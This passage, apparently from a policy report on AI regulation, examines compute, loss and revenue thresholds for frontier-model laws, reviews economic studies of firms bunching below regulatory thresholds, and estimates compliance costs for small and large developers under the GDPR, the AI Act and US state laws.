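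Under such a rule, one company's decisions would change everyone else's duties. If the largest run grew from 10^27 to 10^28 operations, a threshold set at one-tenth of it would rise from 10^26 to 10^27. Developers A and B would both lose their duties, although their models would be no safer than before. GPT-5 also shows that the largest model is not always the most capable. A relative threshold suits a law meant to supervise the leading companies, but it is poorly suited to a law about a fixed danger, such as help with biological weapons.

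#### Capability tests after a compute filter

Any compute threshold covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler proposed testing the models above the threshold, which would let developers of those that proved harmless escape further duties, as they could under early versions of SB 1047. The proposal would still miss dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody would test them.

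Regulators could reduce that second error by testing more models. The median forecast for the end of 2026 is that a filter at 10^25 would cover 77 models and one at 10^26 would cover 24. The lower filter would add about 50 models that had accumulated over several years. That seems manageable if the first test is cheap and only models that fail it face an expensive assessment. Lowering the filter to 10^23 or 10^24 would be much harder, because models at that scale are far more numerous and many of their developers are small.

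#### Counting distillation and inference

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to deal with distillation. A law could cover any distilled model whose teacher was above the compute threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. It could instead lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in Europe. The European Commission's guidelines already count the original model's compute, while New York removed its distillation clause.

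The teacher rule works well when one company trains both the teacher and the student, because that company knows how much compute it used and can pay for testing. The rule is harder to justify when an outsider trains the student. Orca's team of six might have had the duties of a leading laboratory because it trained its model on ChatGPT's answers, yet it could not have known how much compute OpenAI had used. A law could avoid this by applying the rule only when developers distill their own models, but models distilled by outsiders would then remain exempt.

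They also recommend counting inference compute, but it is unclear what a law should count. The total across all users mostly measures a model's popularity. The compute used for each answer depends on the user, who can increase it long after training ends and, with an open-weight model, without the developer's knowledge.

*Beyond Training* examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference directly and finds that 15 already have some technical basis in commercial products. But these methods work only if the company running the model cooperates, and someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can remove its built-in safeguards. Monitoring individual questions also raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring a training run. It would be simpler to test each covered model with far more inference than ordinary users pay for. The results would reflect what a determined user could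 get out of the model, and the law would not need an inference threshold.

#### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposal uses loss, a measure of what the compute achieved, instead of compute itself. Developers would agree on a series of loss limits, and each would promise not to pass the next one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Improvements in training methods would show up in the loss, whereas a compute threshold would not account for them.

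The disadvantage of loss is that it does not reflect later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes OpenAI's data and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but notes that reinforcement learning does not affect this measure. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit would encourage laboratories to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and to use the waiting time to find better training methods. GPT-4o and o3 would have been on the same side of any such limit.

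Loss is also harder to compare between companies than compute, because it depends on the test text and on how each developer divides text into tokens. A regulator would need a common test that no developer had trained on. Developers can measure loss only once training is under way, so a law would still need something like compute to identify in advance which training runs to watch.

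## Studies of how firms behave near a regulatory threshold

A compute threshold gives AI developers a legal reason to choose one size of training run over another, but forecasts of how many models will pass a threshold usually consider only technical and commercial reasons. Economists have measured how companies respond to thresholds in labour, tax, securities and banking law, where there are enough firms for the effect to appear in the statistics, but there are too few AI developers to measure it the same way. The closest evidence from technology comes from export limits on chips and from European rules that depend on a platform's number of users.

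### How economists measure bunching

If firms avoid a threshold, more of them than expected will be just below it and fewer just above. To count the excess, researchers estimate how many firms would be just below that size if the threshold didn't exist. They sort firms into narrow bands by size, fit a smooth curve to the number of firms in each band far from the threshold, and extend the curve across the bands near it.

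Suppose a law's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and an invented industry has these firms near that figure:

| Revenue | Firms the curve predicts | Actual firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $470–480 million | 102 | 102 | 0 |
| $480–490 million | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| $490–500 million | 98 | 138 | +40 |
| $500–510 million | 96 | 60 | −36 |
| $510–520 million | 94 | 80 | −14 |
| $520–530 million | 92 | 92 | 0 |

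There are 50 extra firms below the threshold and 50 missing above it. Some of the firms that moved must have given up more than about $5 million in revenue. The curve predicts 96 firms in the $500–510 million band, about 50 of them in the lower half, so the missing firms could all have come from that half only if every firm in it had moved. But 60 firms stayed in the band, more than the curve predicts for the upper half alone, perhaps because they didn't know about the rule or couldn't easily change their size.

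*Searching for Smurfs* (2023), a paper on money laundering, sets out the method's two assumptions: firms move in only one direction and from a limited range, and the curve would be smooth without the threshold. Researchers cannot check the smoothness directly because, as *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) points out, the data do not reveal the curve's true shape inside the affected range. If a subsidy happens to end at the same size, the method will attribute the subsidy's effect to the regulation. The results are more reliable when researchers can also look at the same firms before the rule existed.

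### Firms that only look smaller

The best-known study concerns France, where firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records covering about 2.2 million firms a year from 1995 to 2007, and based its main estimates on manufacturers in 2000. There were unusually many firms with between about 46 and 49 employees. The number of firms dropped sharply at 50 employees and returned to a regular pattern at about 59. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4 per cent of firms with 47.

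Their estimate of the cost depends less on the bulge than on what happens above it. Larger firms are normally rarer in a predictable proportion, known as a power law. Above 50 employees the proportion was the same, but there were fewer firms at every size than the pattern among smaller firms would predict. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen inferred that the rules make each worker more expensive, so that regulated firms hire fewer people. They put the effect at the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, partly offset by a fixed saving worth 94 per cent of one worker's yearly wage. For a firm that hires its fiftieth employee, the cost is:

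(50 × 0.023) − 0.94 = 0.21 of a yearly wage

The estimated loss to the French economy was 3.4 per cent of GDP, mainly because wages could not fall far enough to offset the cost, which led to unemployment. With fully flexible wages, the estimated loss was 1.3 per cent.

Other economists doubt that the bulge is real. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, compared the number of employees that firms declared on tax forms with the number calculated from payroll records under the same definition. The spike at 49 did not appear in the payroll data. About half of firms just below the threshold declared fewer employees than they had, compared with about 70 per cent of firms with 50 employees. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, and firms with 51 to leave out two, which is hard to explain as careless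 counting.

A false figure on the tax form carried little risk, because it did not affect the firm's taxes and inspectors had no reason to check it. But it was often the only public information about the firm's size, and unions used it to find firms that should have a works council. About 25 per cent of firms that declared just under 50 employees had a council or had tried to elect one, against 60 per cent of those that declared more. When Askenazy and colleagues sorted the same firms by their true size, this share barely jumped at 50. Firms that under-reported grew about as fast as the others afterwards.

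Garicano and colleagues thought misreporting was unlikely to explain their results, citing heavy fines, 2,190 government inspectors and the difficulty of hiding people who have contracts and pension rights. The payroll evidence undermines that argument, since firms did not have to hide anyone and only had to write a smaller number on a form that nobody checked. A better defence is that their cost estimate comes mostly from the lower number of firms above 50 employees, and that they obtained similar results from payroll data.

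Two problems with the cost estimate remain. Garicano and colleagues assume that firms above the threshold obey the rules, but many had no works council. They also count the resources spent on compliance as a loss. In the version with flexible wages, only 0.02 per cent of GDP was lost because workers were in the wrong firms, and compliance made up nearly all the rest of the 1.3 per cent. If works councils and safety committees benefit employees or the public, part of that spending is not wasted. The researchers found no sign that employees accepted lower wages in return for these benefits, but they acknowledge that their estimate leaves out any benefits to the rest of society.

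A French government institute has since repeated the comparison with newer data. Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif*, counted 1,213 firms with 49 employees in the 2018 tax filings and only 537 with 50. Payroll-based figures for the same year had no such gap. Firms with 30 to 49 employees were slightly more numerous than a power law fitted to other sizes would predict, by about 4,370 on average. By 2018, 20 per cent of the firms that had 40 to 45 employees in 2015 had reached 50, while 26 per cent of those that had 50 to 55 had reached 60. The threshold may therefore discourage some growth well before firms reach it, but the effect is modest, and the departure from the power law might have another cause.

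Spain's €6 million revenue threshold changes only how closely the tax authorities monitor firms. Firms that report more than this come under a special unit with more auditors per firm, but face the same tax rates and rules. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) used accounts from 1995 to 2007 for more than 80 per cent of registered businesses with revenue between €3 million and €9 million. The excess of firms below the threshold implied an average cut of €94,000 in reported revenue. After adjusting for firms that did not respond to the threshold, the estimate for those that did was between €276,000 and €520,000, or 4.6 to 8.7 per cent of revenue.

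To test whether firms had really shrunk, the researchers compared spending on materials and wages. If productive firms had held back their output, both should have been a smaller share of revenue just below the threshold than just above it. The wage share was smaller below the threshold, but the materials share was larger. That fits tax evasion better, because a firm that cheats has reasons to overstate its purchases and understate both its sales and its wages. The bunching was also stronger among wholesalers and heavy manufacturers than among shops and restaurants. Sales between businesses leave records that an auditor can match, so firms that make them have more reason to avoid scrutiny.

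*Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) reviews two other studies with similar gaps between self-reported and independently recorded figures. A spike in self-reported figures is therefore weak evidence that a regulation stopped firms from growing.

### Companies and banks that changed their behaviour

Publicly traded American companies have sometimes made real changes to stay below a threshold. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals, requires managers to assess their company's financial controls and an outside auditor to check the assessment. The securities regulator repeatedly postponed this duty for companies whose "public float" (the market value of shares held by outsiders) was below $75 million.

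*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) compared companies that had the postponement with companies that did not and had a market value of up to $150 million. The second group had little reason to shrink, because a company that had crossed the threshold could generally leave that group only if its revenue and float both fell below $25 million for two years. The sample had 6,946 yearly observations, some from before the Act and some from June 2003 to the end of 2005. Relative to the second group, the Act made companies with the postponement 8.5 percentage points more likely to still be below $75 million a year later.

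These companies invested less, bought fewer other businesses, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. The regulator measured public float on the last business day of a company's second financial quarter. In that quarter the companies announced more bad news and reported lower earnings, which would tend to depress the share price on the measurement day. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether managers wanted to save their shareholders money or to avoid scrutiny of themselves.

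The response was small and did not last. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected public float figures from company filings for 1993 to 2015 and found no bunching before the Act. Afterwards, there were 151 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 predicted by the smooth curve, an excess of about 13 per cent. Nearly all of the excess came from 2003 to 2009. Bunching almost disappeared from 2010, when Congress made small companies' exemption from the outside auditor's check permanent.

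Dharmapala concludes that the burden was probably smaller than critics claimed, at least in later years. He is cautious because a company may also decline to bunch below the threshold if holding down its share price is expensive. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, did find that companies generally paid more for audits once they lost their exemption, but many evidently preferred the added cost to staying small.

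The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set asset thresholds for banks. Extra rules began at $10 billion, and above $50 billion a bank had to undergo stress tests and write a plan for its own orderly failure (Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2016). *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) used share prices to show that investors expected the rules to cost banks above the thresholds more than they gained. It also found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks and charged higher interest rates. These banks appear to have actually limited their growth, choosing the most profitable loans because they could make only a few more.

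Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, inferred the cost of Dodd-Frank from how far banks went to stay below its thresholds. The cost was substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. Lawmakers have reason to expect a similar gap when AI developers estimate what a safety law would cost them.

Avoiding a threshold may do more harm when it affects research. ITIF (2021), an American technology think tank, summarises a study by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen of more than 150,000 French firms. When their markets grew, firms just below 50 employees were less likely than others to respond with new patents. The result deserves some caution because Askenazy and colleagues list this study among those that relied on the size firms declared.

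### Nvidia's chips for China

Export controls show how quickly a technology company can design around a regulatory threshold. In October 2022 the American government restricted sales to China of chips that both reached a certain computing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data speed matters because thousands of chips have to work together to train a large model.

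Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions. By November the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of its newer H100 chip, the H800. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 legally by reducing only the data speed, which mattered less to its customers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

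In October 2023 the government dropped the condition on data speed, so that computing performance alone could bring a chip under the rule. It also added a limit on performance per square millimetre of chip, which prevented companies from avoiding the rule by dividing a powerful chip into several small ones. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had only about 15 per cent of the H100's computing performance but faster memory, making it useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, though it agreed that summer to allow sales again.

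The revised rule had some effect, because the H20 was much worse for training than the H800. But the first gap took a year to close, and by then Chinese companies had bought large numbers of the chips it allowed. Nvidia also had a far stronger incentive to stay under the threshold than SB 53 or the AI Act gives AI developers, because it stood to lose most of its sales in a large market. An AI developer that crosses a threshold has to write reports and pay for tests.

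The American state laws have the same weakness as the 2022 rule. Most of their duties apply only to developers that meet both a compute and a revenue threshold, so a company can avoid those duties by staying below whichever threshold is easier to avoid.

### How platforms count their own users

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, companies count their own users. Every online platform and search engine must publish its average number of monthly users in the EU at least once every six months, and the Commission can place those with 45 million or more in the top tier. Services in that tier must assess the risks they pose to society and pay for yearly audits. The Commission can set a counting method under the Act, but had not done so when the first figures were due in February 2023.

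Some of those figures were surprisingly low. Pornhub reported about 33 million users, but the Commission decided in December 2023 that it had more than 45 million and put it in the top tier. Telegram reported 41 million in early 2024, and the Commission looked into whether the true number was higher. Some services really are just under the limit, so a figure in that range doesn't prove manipulation. Manipulation is hard to identify because outsiders can only estimate how many people use a service, and even the company has trouble counting people who visit without logging in or use several devices.

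The clothing retailer Zalando had more than 83 million monthly visitors to its site, but it disputed how many should count. Much of what it sells is its own stock, and the Act's rules for platforms concern material that other people supply. Zalando therefore argued that only visitors who saw goods from outside sellers should count. It estimated these at about 31 million, based on the outside sellers' share of sales. The EU's General Court rejected the argument in September 2025, holding that the Commission could count all the visitors because Zalando could not tell which of them had seen the outside sellers' goods. Zalando said it would appeal.

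The judgment gives companies a reason to keep good records, because a company that cannot separate its users may have to count all of them. A week later, the Commission lost a related case over the fees it charged Meta and TikTok for their supervision. It had calculated the fees using its own method of counting users, and the court held that it should have adopted that method through a delegated act, which the European Parliament and the Council can block.

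For ChatGPT, it is unclear which part of the product to count. The Act covers platforms and search engines, and a chatbot that writes its own answers does not clearly belong to either group. OpenAI therefore published a figure only for ChatGPT's search function. It reported about 11 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to October 2024, 41 million for the six months to March 2025 and 120 million for the six months to September 2025. In autumn 2025, the Commission said it was assessing whether to put the service in the top tier.

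The middle figure was just below 45 million, but OpenAI showed little sign of trying to stay there. A company whose product triples its users in half a year gains much more from growth than it could save by avoiding an audit. Bunching is more likely among firms that grow slowly enough to spend years near a threshold.

### Whether AI developers avoid thresholds

No AI developer is publicly known to have limited a model's training compute, or its own revenue, to stay below a legal threshold, and no published study has measured bunching among AI developers. The concern that developers will stop training just short of 10^25 or 10^26 operations is still a prediction.

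The lack of cases is only weak evidence that developers don't avoid the thresholds. SB 53's duties began in January 2026 and the European Commission could not fine model providers until that August, so developers planned many current models before the rules had much force. There are also too few models for the usual method, which looks for an excess of observations just below a threshold. Dharmapala's curve predicted more than a thousand observations just below the Sarbanes-Oxley threshold, whereas the median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24 models worldwide above 10^26 operations.

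Poor measurement would hide a bulge even if there were more models. Garicano and colleagues calculated that the bulge in the French data would be almost impossible to see if the recorded size of firms were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. Outside estimates of training compute are at least that uncertain, since the choice of multiplier in the standard formula alone can change the result by that much.

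A model may fall below a threshold for reasons unrelated to regulation. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a third of the compute set by the European threshold, but it had limited access to chips and strong reasons to train efficiently. To show avoidance, an investigator would need something like a company's original plan for a training run and evidence that lawyers had the run cut short. SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks, but that protection would not clearly cover someone who revealed such a decision, because staying below a threshold is legal.

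The leading laboratories have little incentive to stay below a compute threshold. Under SB 53, a company that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer, so making its next model smaller would spare it only the report on that model, not its company-wide duties. A European start-up that plans its first model at 1.1 × 10^25 operations has a stronger incentive. It could cut the training compute by a tenth, lose very little performance and avoid the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, though the Commission could still designate the model.

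### Which thresholds are easiest to avoid

Bunching is greatest where those subject to a rule also produce the number that triggers it. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) gives an extreme example from Colombia, where public bodies estimate a contract's value and stricter purchasing rules apply above certain amounts. In the last 5 per cent below the limit for small purchases, there were 7.2 times as many contracts as a smooth curve would predict. About a quarter of the excess was exactly at the limit, which the law allows. Near the limit for full tenders, there were 2.7 times as many contracts as predicted. By comparison, the excess of American companies below $75 million was 13 per cent, and those companies had to influence a share price set by the market.

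For AI developers, the ease of avoidance depends on how much they control the figure and on how far they are from the threshold.

| Trigger | Ways to stay below it | What it costs the developer | Drafting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Stop early, leave out some stages when counting, or distil another model | Little just above the threshold, a lot far above it | Count all stages together, including compute used for the model being distilled |
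| Revenue | Delay sales or book them in a related company | Late or lost income | Count affiliates together and use more than one year |
| AI spending | Record research as another kind of expense | Little, unless an auditor objects | Define which expenses count and require audited figures |
| Users | Define "user" or the product narrowly | Almost nothing | Set one counting method and let the regulator make its own estimate |

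B could avoid a compute threshold of 10^26 operations only by cutting its training run by two-thirds, but it needs no effort to stay below $500 million in revenue. A bank's total assets are harder to dispute than any of the figures in the table. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* describes asset thresholds as objective and transparent.

The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together, which deals with companies that split themselves up. In France, a court or an agreement can treat related firms as one and add up their employees. Mikayelyan and colleagues think this may explain why they found no sign that firms near 50 employees were forming groups of companies to escape the rules.

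Longer measurement periods make it harder for firms to gain from timing. An American company that depressed its share price for one day could remain exempt for a year. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month totals would leave much less to gain from moving a contract from December to January. However, a long period can delay a duty that is needed now. Since 2020, many French duties have applied only after a firm has been above the threshold for five years in a row, and a single full year below it restarts the count. That delay may be tolerable for a duty to provide a staff canteen, but an AI start-up could release several generations of models in that time.

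Lawmakers can also make it hard to leave a tier. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission did this when it imposed duties on companies at $75 million and lifted them only if the company fell below $25 million. This stops companies from repeatedly crossing the threshold, but it makes the first crossing more costly, so a company that has never crossed has a stronger reason to stay below.

Phasing duties in has the best direct evidence. In 2019 American bank regulators replaced the single large-bank category above $50 billion with four categories, each of which added a smaller set of rules. Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, studied the years from 2016 to 2023 and found that the change reduced bunching. Smaller steps would also help the company in the first section, which stood to make $500,000 from a contract but would owe $2 million a year in new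 compliance costs. If lawmakers split those costs into five steps of $400,000 at different levels of revenue, the contract would still earn the company $100,000 in the first year. This would work only for duties that can be divided. A developer can publish a shorter report or test for fewer dangers, but partial security measures may not prevent the theft of a model.

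## What compliance costs small firms when the rules cover everyone

A firm cannot escape a size-neutral rule by staying small. It has to comply, break the law or give up the regulated activity. AI laws are too new to show how small firms choose among these options, so the best evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It governs how organisations handle personal data about people in the EU. The maximum fine for a company of any size is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher.

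The GDPR has one notable concession to small firms. Those with fewer than 250 employees need not keep a full record of how they handle personal data, unless they handle it regularly or in risky ways. Almost any firm with a payroll handles data regularly, so few benefit. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted to extend the relief to firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, and to make high risk the main reason for losing it. National governments still have to approve the change, according to a Czech news report, První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026). The European Commission expects savings of €380 million a year and originally estimated that the new category would include nearly 38,000 mid-sized firms. That is about €10,000 a year for each of these firms if they receive all the savings.

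In *A view from Brussels*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Roccia expects the change to do "barely anything", because firms must still work out whether their data handling is high-risk and many will keep the records anyway because they are useful. An AI law that exempted small developers unless their models were dangerous would have a similar drawback, since a developer might have to pay for the tests to find out whether it was exempt from them.

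### Apps that disappeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available fell by about a third around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 per cent. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 installations fell by nearly as much, so the missing apps included some that people would have used. The paper estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32 per cent of the benefit they got from apps.

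A response from the University of Oxford (2022) attributes many of the removals to Google. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and it then removed old apps on a large scale for the first time. Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters, much as it had before.

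This is a persuasive explanation for much of the drop in existing apps. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. That suggests a real but smaller effect, although the survey missed developers who had already left the business.

The Oxford response is less convincing about new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps fell by about half on Apple's store too, which Google's clear-out cannot explain. But the GDPR applied to almost any developer with European users, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and some other worldwide change may have contributed. The study also didn't compare small developers with large ones, so it doesn't show which group lost more.

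Its estimate of consumers' losses also doesn't include the value of privacy. Apps asked for less sensitive information after the GDPR, though this partly continued an earlier trend. Nearly all the surveyed developers who sold data to other companies said their revenue had fallen. A study of the app market treats that as a cost, but discouraging such sales is arguably part of the purpose of a privacy law.

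### Customers and investors

A rule can also hurt small firms by changing which suppliers their customers trust. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which outside companies provided each site's advertising, visitor statistics and other tools. One week after the GDPR took effect, sites had 15 per cent fewer links to these suppliers. Sites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent.

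Three-quarters of the drop happened within two days of the deadline, which makes the GDPR by far the most likely cause. The long-term effect is much less clear. By the end of the year both measures had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where sites still had 6 per cent fewer links and concentration was 6 per cent higher. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until late 2020, so site owners may have relaxed once they saw little enforcement. The industry was also growing, which could have hidden a lasting loss.

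An exemption might not protect a small AI developer from losing customers to larger ones. A hospital that worries about its own liability may prefer developer A's model to B's because A has a large compliance department. Exempting B would save it money but could make the hospital even more cautious.

INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarises a study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, who compared venture deals across regions from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, monthly deals in the EU fell by 26 per cent relative to the United States. The fall was 30 per cent for companies up to three years old and 31 per cent for those that relied more on data. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so a boom in American investment is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

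In a later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that American investors led 21 per cent fewer deals in the EU. The estimated fall for EU investors was 13 per cent but not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. Americans also joined more deals that Europeans led. This suggests that uncertainty was part of the problem, since distant investors would find it harder to judge whether a start-up complied.

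That kind of uncertainty can fade as regulators and courts explain a law, and neither study covers the years after 2019. A drop in deals also doesn't show how many start-ups closed or what compliance cost them. Two of the researchers on the 2025 study acknowledge support from Data Catalyst, a technology policy group.

### Costs by size of firm

The most direct comparison of small and large firms is *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024). It uses billing records from a major cloud-computing company to study about 37,000 firms that operated only in Europe or only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26 per cent less data than similar American firms and used 15 per cent less computing.

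The researchers inferred the cost of the law from these choices. They first estimated how firms change their mix of data and computing when prices change, then calculated how much more expensive data must have become to explain the shift after 2018. The increase averaged 22 per cent across all firms, 29 per cent for the fifth with the fewest employees and 14 per cent for the fifth with the most.

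Small firms paid more per unit of data for work that grows with the amount of data, such as security and answering customers' requests. This was in addition to any disadvantage from fixed costs. Larger firms may have paid less because they had better lawyers and engineers.

The effect on total costs was small because data is a minor expense for most firms. At software companies, the cost of storing and processing information rose by 5.3 per cent, and information makes up about 11.8 per cent of their spending:

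0.053 × 0.118 = 0.006, or about 0.6 per cent of total costs

The increase was 0.16 per cent in services and 0.08 per cent in manufacturing. If the 0.6 per cent varies with firm size in the same proportion as the cost of data, it is about 0.8 per cent for the smallest software firms and 0.4 per cent for the largest. That is about $24,000 a year for a company with $3 million in revenue and costs close to its revenue, and nearly $80 million for one with $20 billion.

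The burden on small firms was probably higher than Demirer and colleagues estimate, because they leave out fixed costs, such as appointing a data protection officer. Their estimate also includes only firms that used the cloud service both before and after the law took effect, so it misses any that closed or never started. It does not count the benefits of privacy. One of the researchers works at Microsoft, which sells cloud services.

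Surveys that include fixed costs give much higher figures. Demirer and colleagues cite estimates of GDPR compliance costs ranging from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest companies. For a company with $3 million in revenue, $1.7 million would be 57 per cent of revenue. That figure cannot be typical, because the GDPR affects more than 20 million firms. At $1.7 million each, they would spend more than $34 trillion, far above the EU's yearly economic output. Consultancies, which earn money from compliance work and tend to have larger clients, ran some of the surveys.

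### The dispute over the AI Act's costs

With its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission published a cost study by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that compliance would add 17 per cent to the cost of a high-risk AI system if its provider previously met none of the requirements. The study assumed that 10 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk.

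Three months later, Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) put the total cost at €31 billion over five years. Mueller worked at the Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of the think tank ITIF. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* calls the Center a "high-profile US lobbyist" and also criticises the Commission's analysis.

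CEPS replied that Mueller seemed to have applied the 17 per cent to all AI investment. Correcting this error alone, using the study's assumption about high-risk systems, would reduce the total from €31 billion to about €3 billion. It would fall further because many companies already do some of what the law requires, such as checking that their systems are accurate.

Mueller also warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. The two sides disagree less about this figure than their argument suggests. CEPS had estimated that a new quality management system, a set of documented procedures for developing and checking products, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance is about €400,000. That is a fair upper estimate for a company that has no such system, but not for a typical company.

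ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff defended leaving the cost of a quality system out of the official assessment because most companies that make AI systems already have one. That may be reasonable for estimating the total cost to Europe, but the average across all companies can be low even if a few start-ups pay nearly the full price. Companies without a quality system are likely to be new, and new companies are the ones that exemptions are meant to help.

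The table shows these estimates as shares of revenue, assuming $1.15 to the euro. It uses the same price for a quality system at both companies, although the larger one would need a more elaborate system.

| Cost | Company with $3 million in revenue | Company with $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Higher data costs under the GDPR, for a software firm | About 0.8% | About 0.4% |
| GDPR costs in surveys ($1.7 million and $70 million) | 57% | 0.35% |
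| Setting up a quality system under the AI Act | 7–13% | 0.001–0.002% |
| Maintaining it for a year | 2.7% | 0.0004% |

C, the companion-app company, has $3 million in revenue but would need a quality system only if its app counted as high-risk. The estimates also predate the Act's simplified procedures for small companies and its rules for general-purpose models. A company with several high-risk products can reuse much of the same system, which lowers the cost per product.

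Later figures come mainly from business groups. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, puts the cost of the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which reports this figure, asks lawmakers to postpone the Act's deadlines. Over five years, the cost would be about five times the corrected version of Mueller's estimate. The association's members also say their total compliance costs have risen by 13 per cent in six years, but nearly 40 new technology laws contributed to the increase. Jia and colleagues cite a report by BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, in which more than half of small and medium-sized companies named regulation and paperwork as their greatest challenge. This shows that these companies find regulation difficult, but not what any particular duty costs them.

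### Cheap duties and expensive ones

The cost of each duty in a law is a better guide to exemptions than the law's total cost. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 combine duties that a few employees could do in a week with others that need specialist teams. The prices below are assumptions, chosen to show how much this difference matters.

| Duty | Assumed cost | Share of $3 million | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
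| Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation | $3,000 a year for legal advice and staff notices | 0.1% | 0.00002% |
| Publishing a basic report on a model | $10,000 | 0.3% | 0.00005% |
| Reporting an incident | $10,000 per incident | 0.3% | 0.00005% |
| Independent audit | $500,000 a year | 17% | 0.0025% |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | $1 million a year | 33% | 0.005% |

A large laboratory would spend more than the small company on its audit and tests because it has more models and staff to check. But even if it spent 100 times as much, the $150 million total would be 0.75 per cent of its $20 billion revenue, while the small company would spend half its revenue.

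The first three duties are cheap partly because they require little until something happens. A company has to report accidents only if it has them, and one that never punishes a whistleblower mainly has to tell its staff about their rights. California's law partly follows this division. It forbids every frontier developer to retaliate against safety staff, but requires only large ones to set up a channel for those staff to raise concerns anonymously.

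A cheap duty can still lead to expensive work. Writing a safety policy takes days, but carrying out the thorough testing it promises may cost millions. An incident report is short, but the developer must first be able to detect incidents, and a 72-hour deadline requires someone to be available over a weekend. Small duties also add up, and ten that cost $10,000 each would take 3.3 per cent of the revenue of a company that brings in $3 million. A common form for California, New York and Illinois would therefore help small developers even if each state kept its own law.

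Measuring compliance costs against revenue can overstate the burden on a start-up with rich investors, such as B. A $1 million test is only about 0.15 per cent of B's yearly AI spending. D, the university group, has little money of any kind, so even one such test could end its project.

The less a duty costs, the less harm it has to prevent to be worthwhile. A $10,000 duty needs to reduce risk only a hundredth as much as a $1 million test to justify its cost. Regulators can also learn as much from a small company's accident as from a large company's. These are good reasons to apply basic reporting and whistleblower rules to every developer whose work could plausibly cause serious harm.

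The case for exempting small developers is much stronger for audits and dangerous-capability tests, unless there is a specific reason to think their models are dangerous. Governments can also keep the duty and reduce its cost. A public testing institute could develop one set of biology tests and run them free for groups like D, which would then pay only for the staff time needed to give access to the model.

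## Experiments and cases on serious harm from small developers

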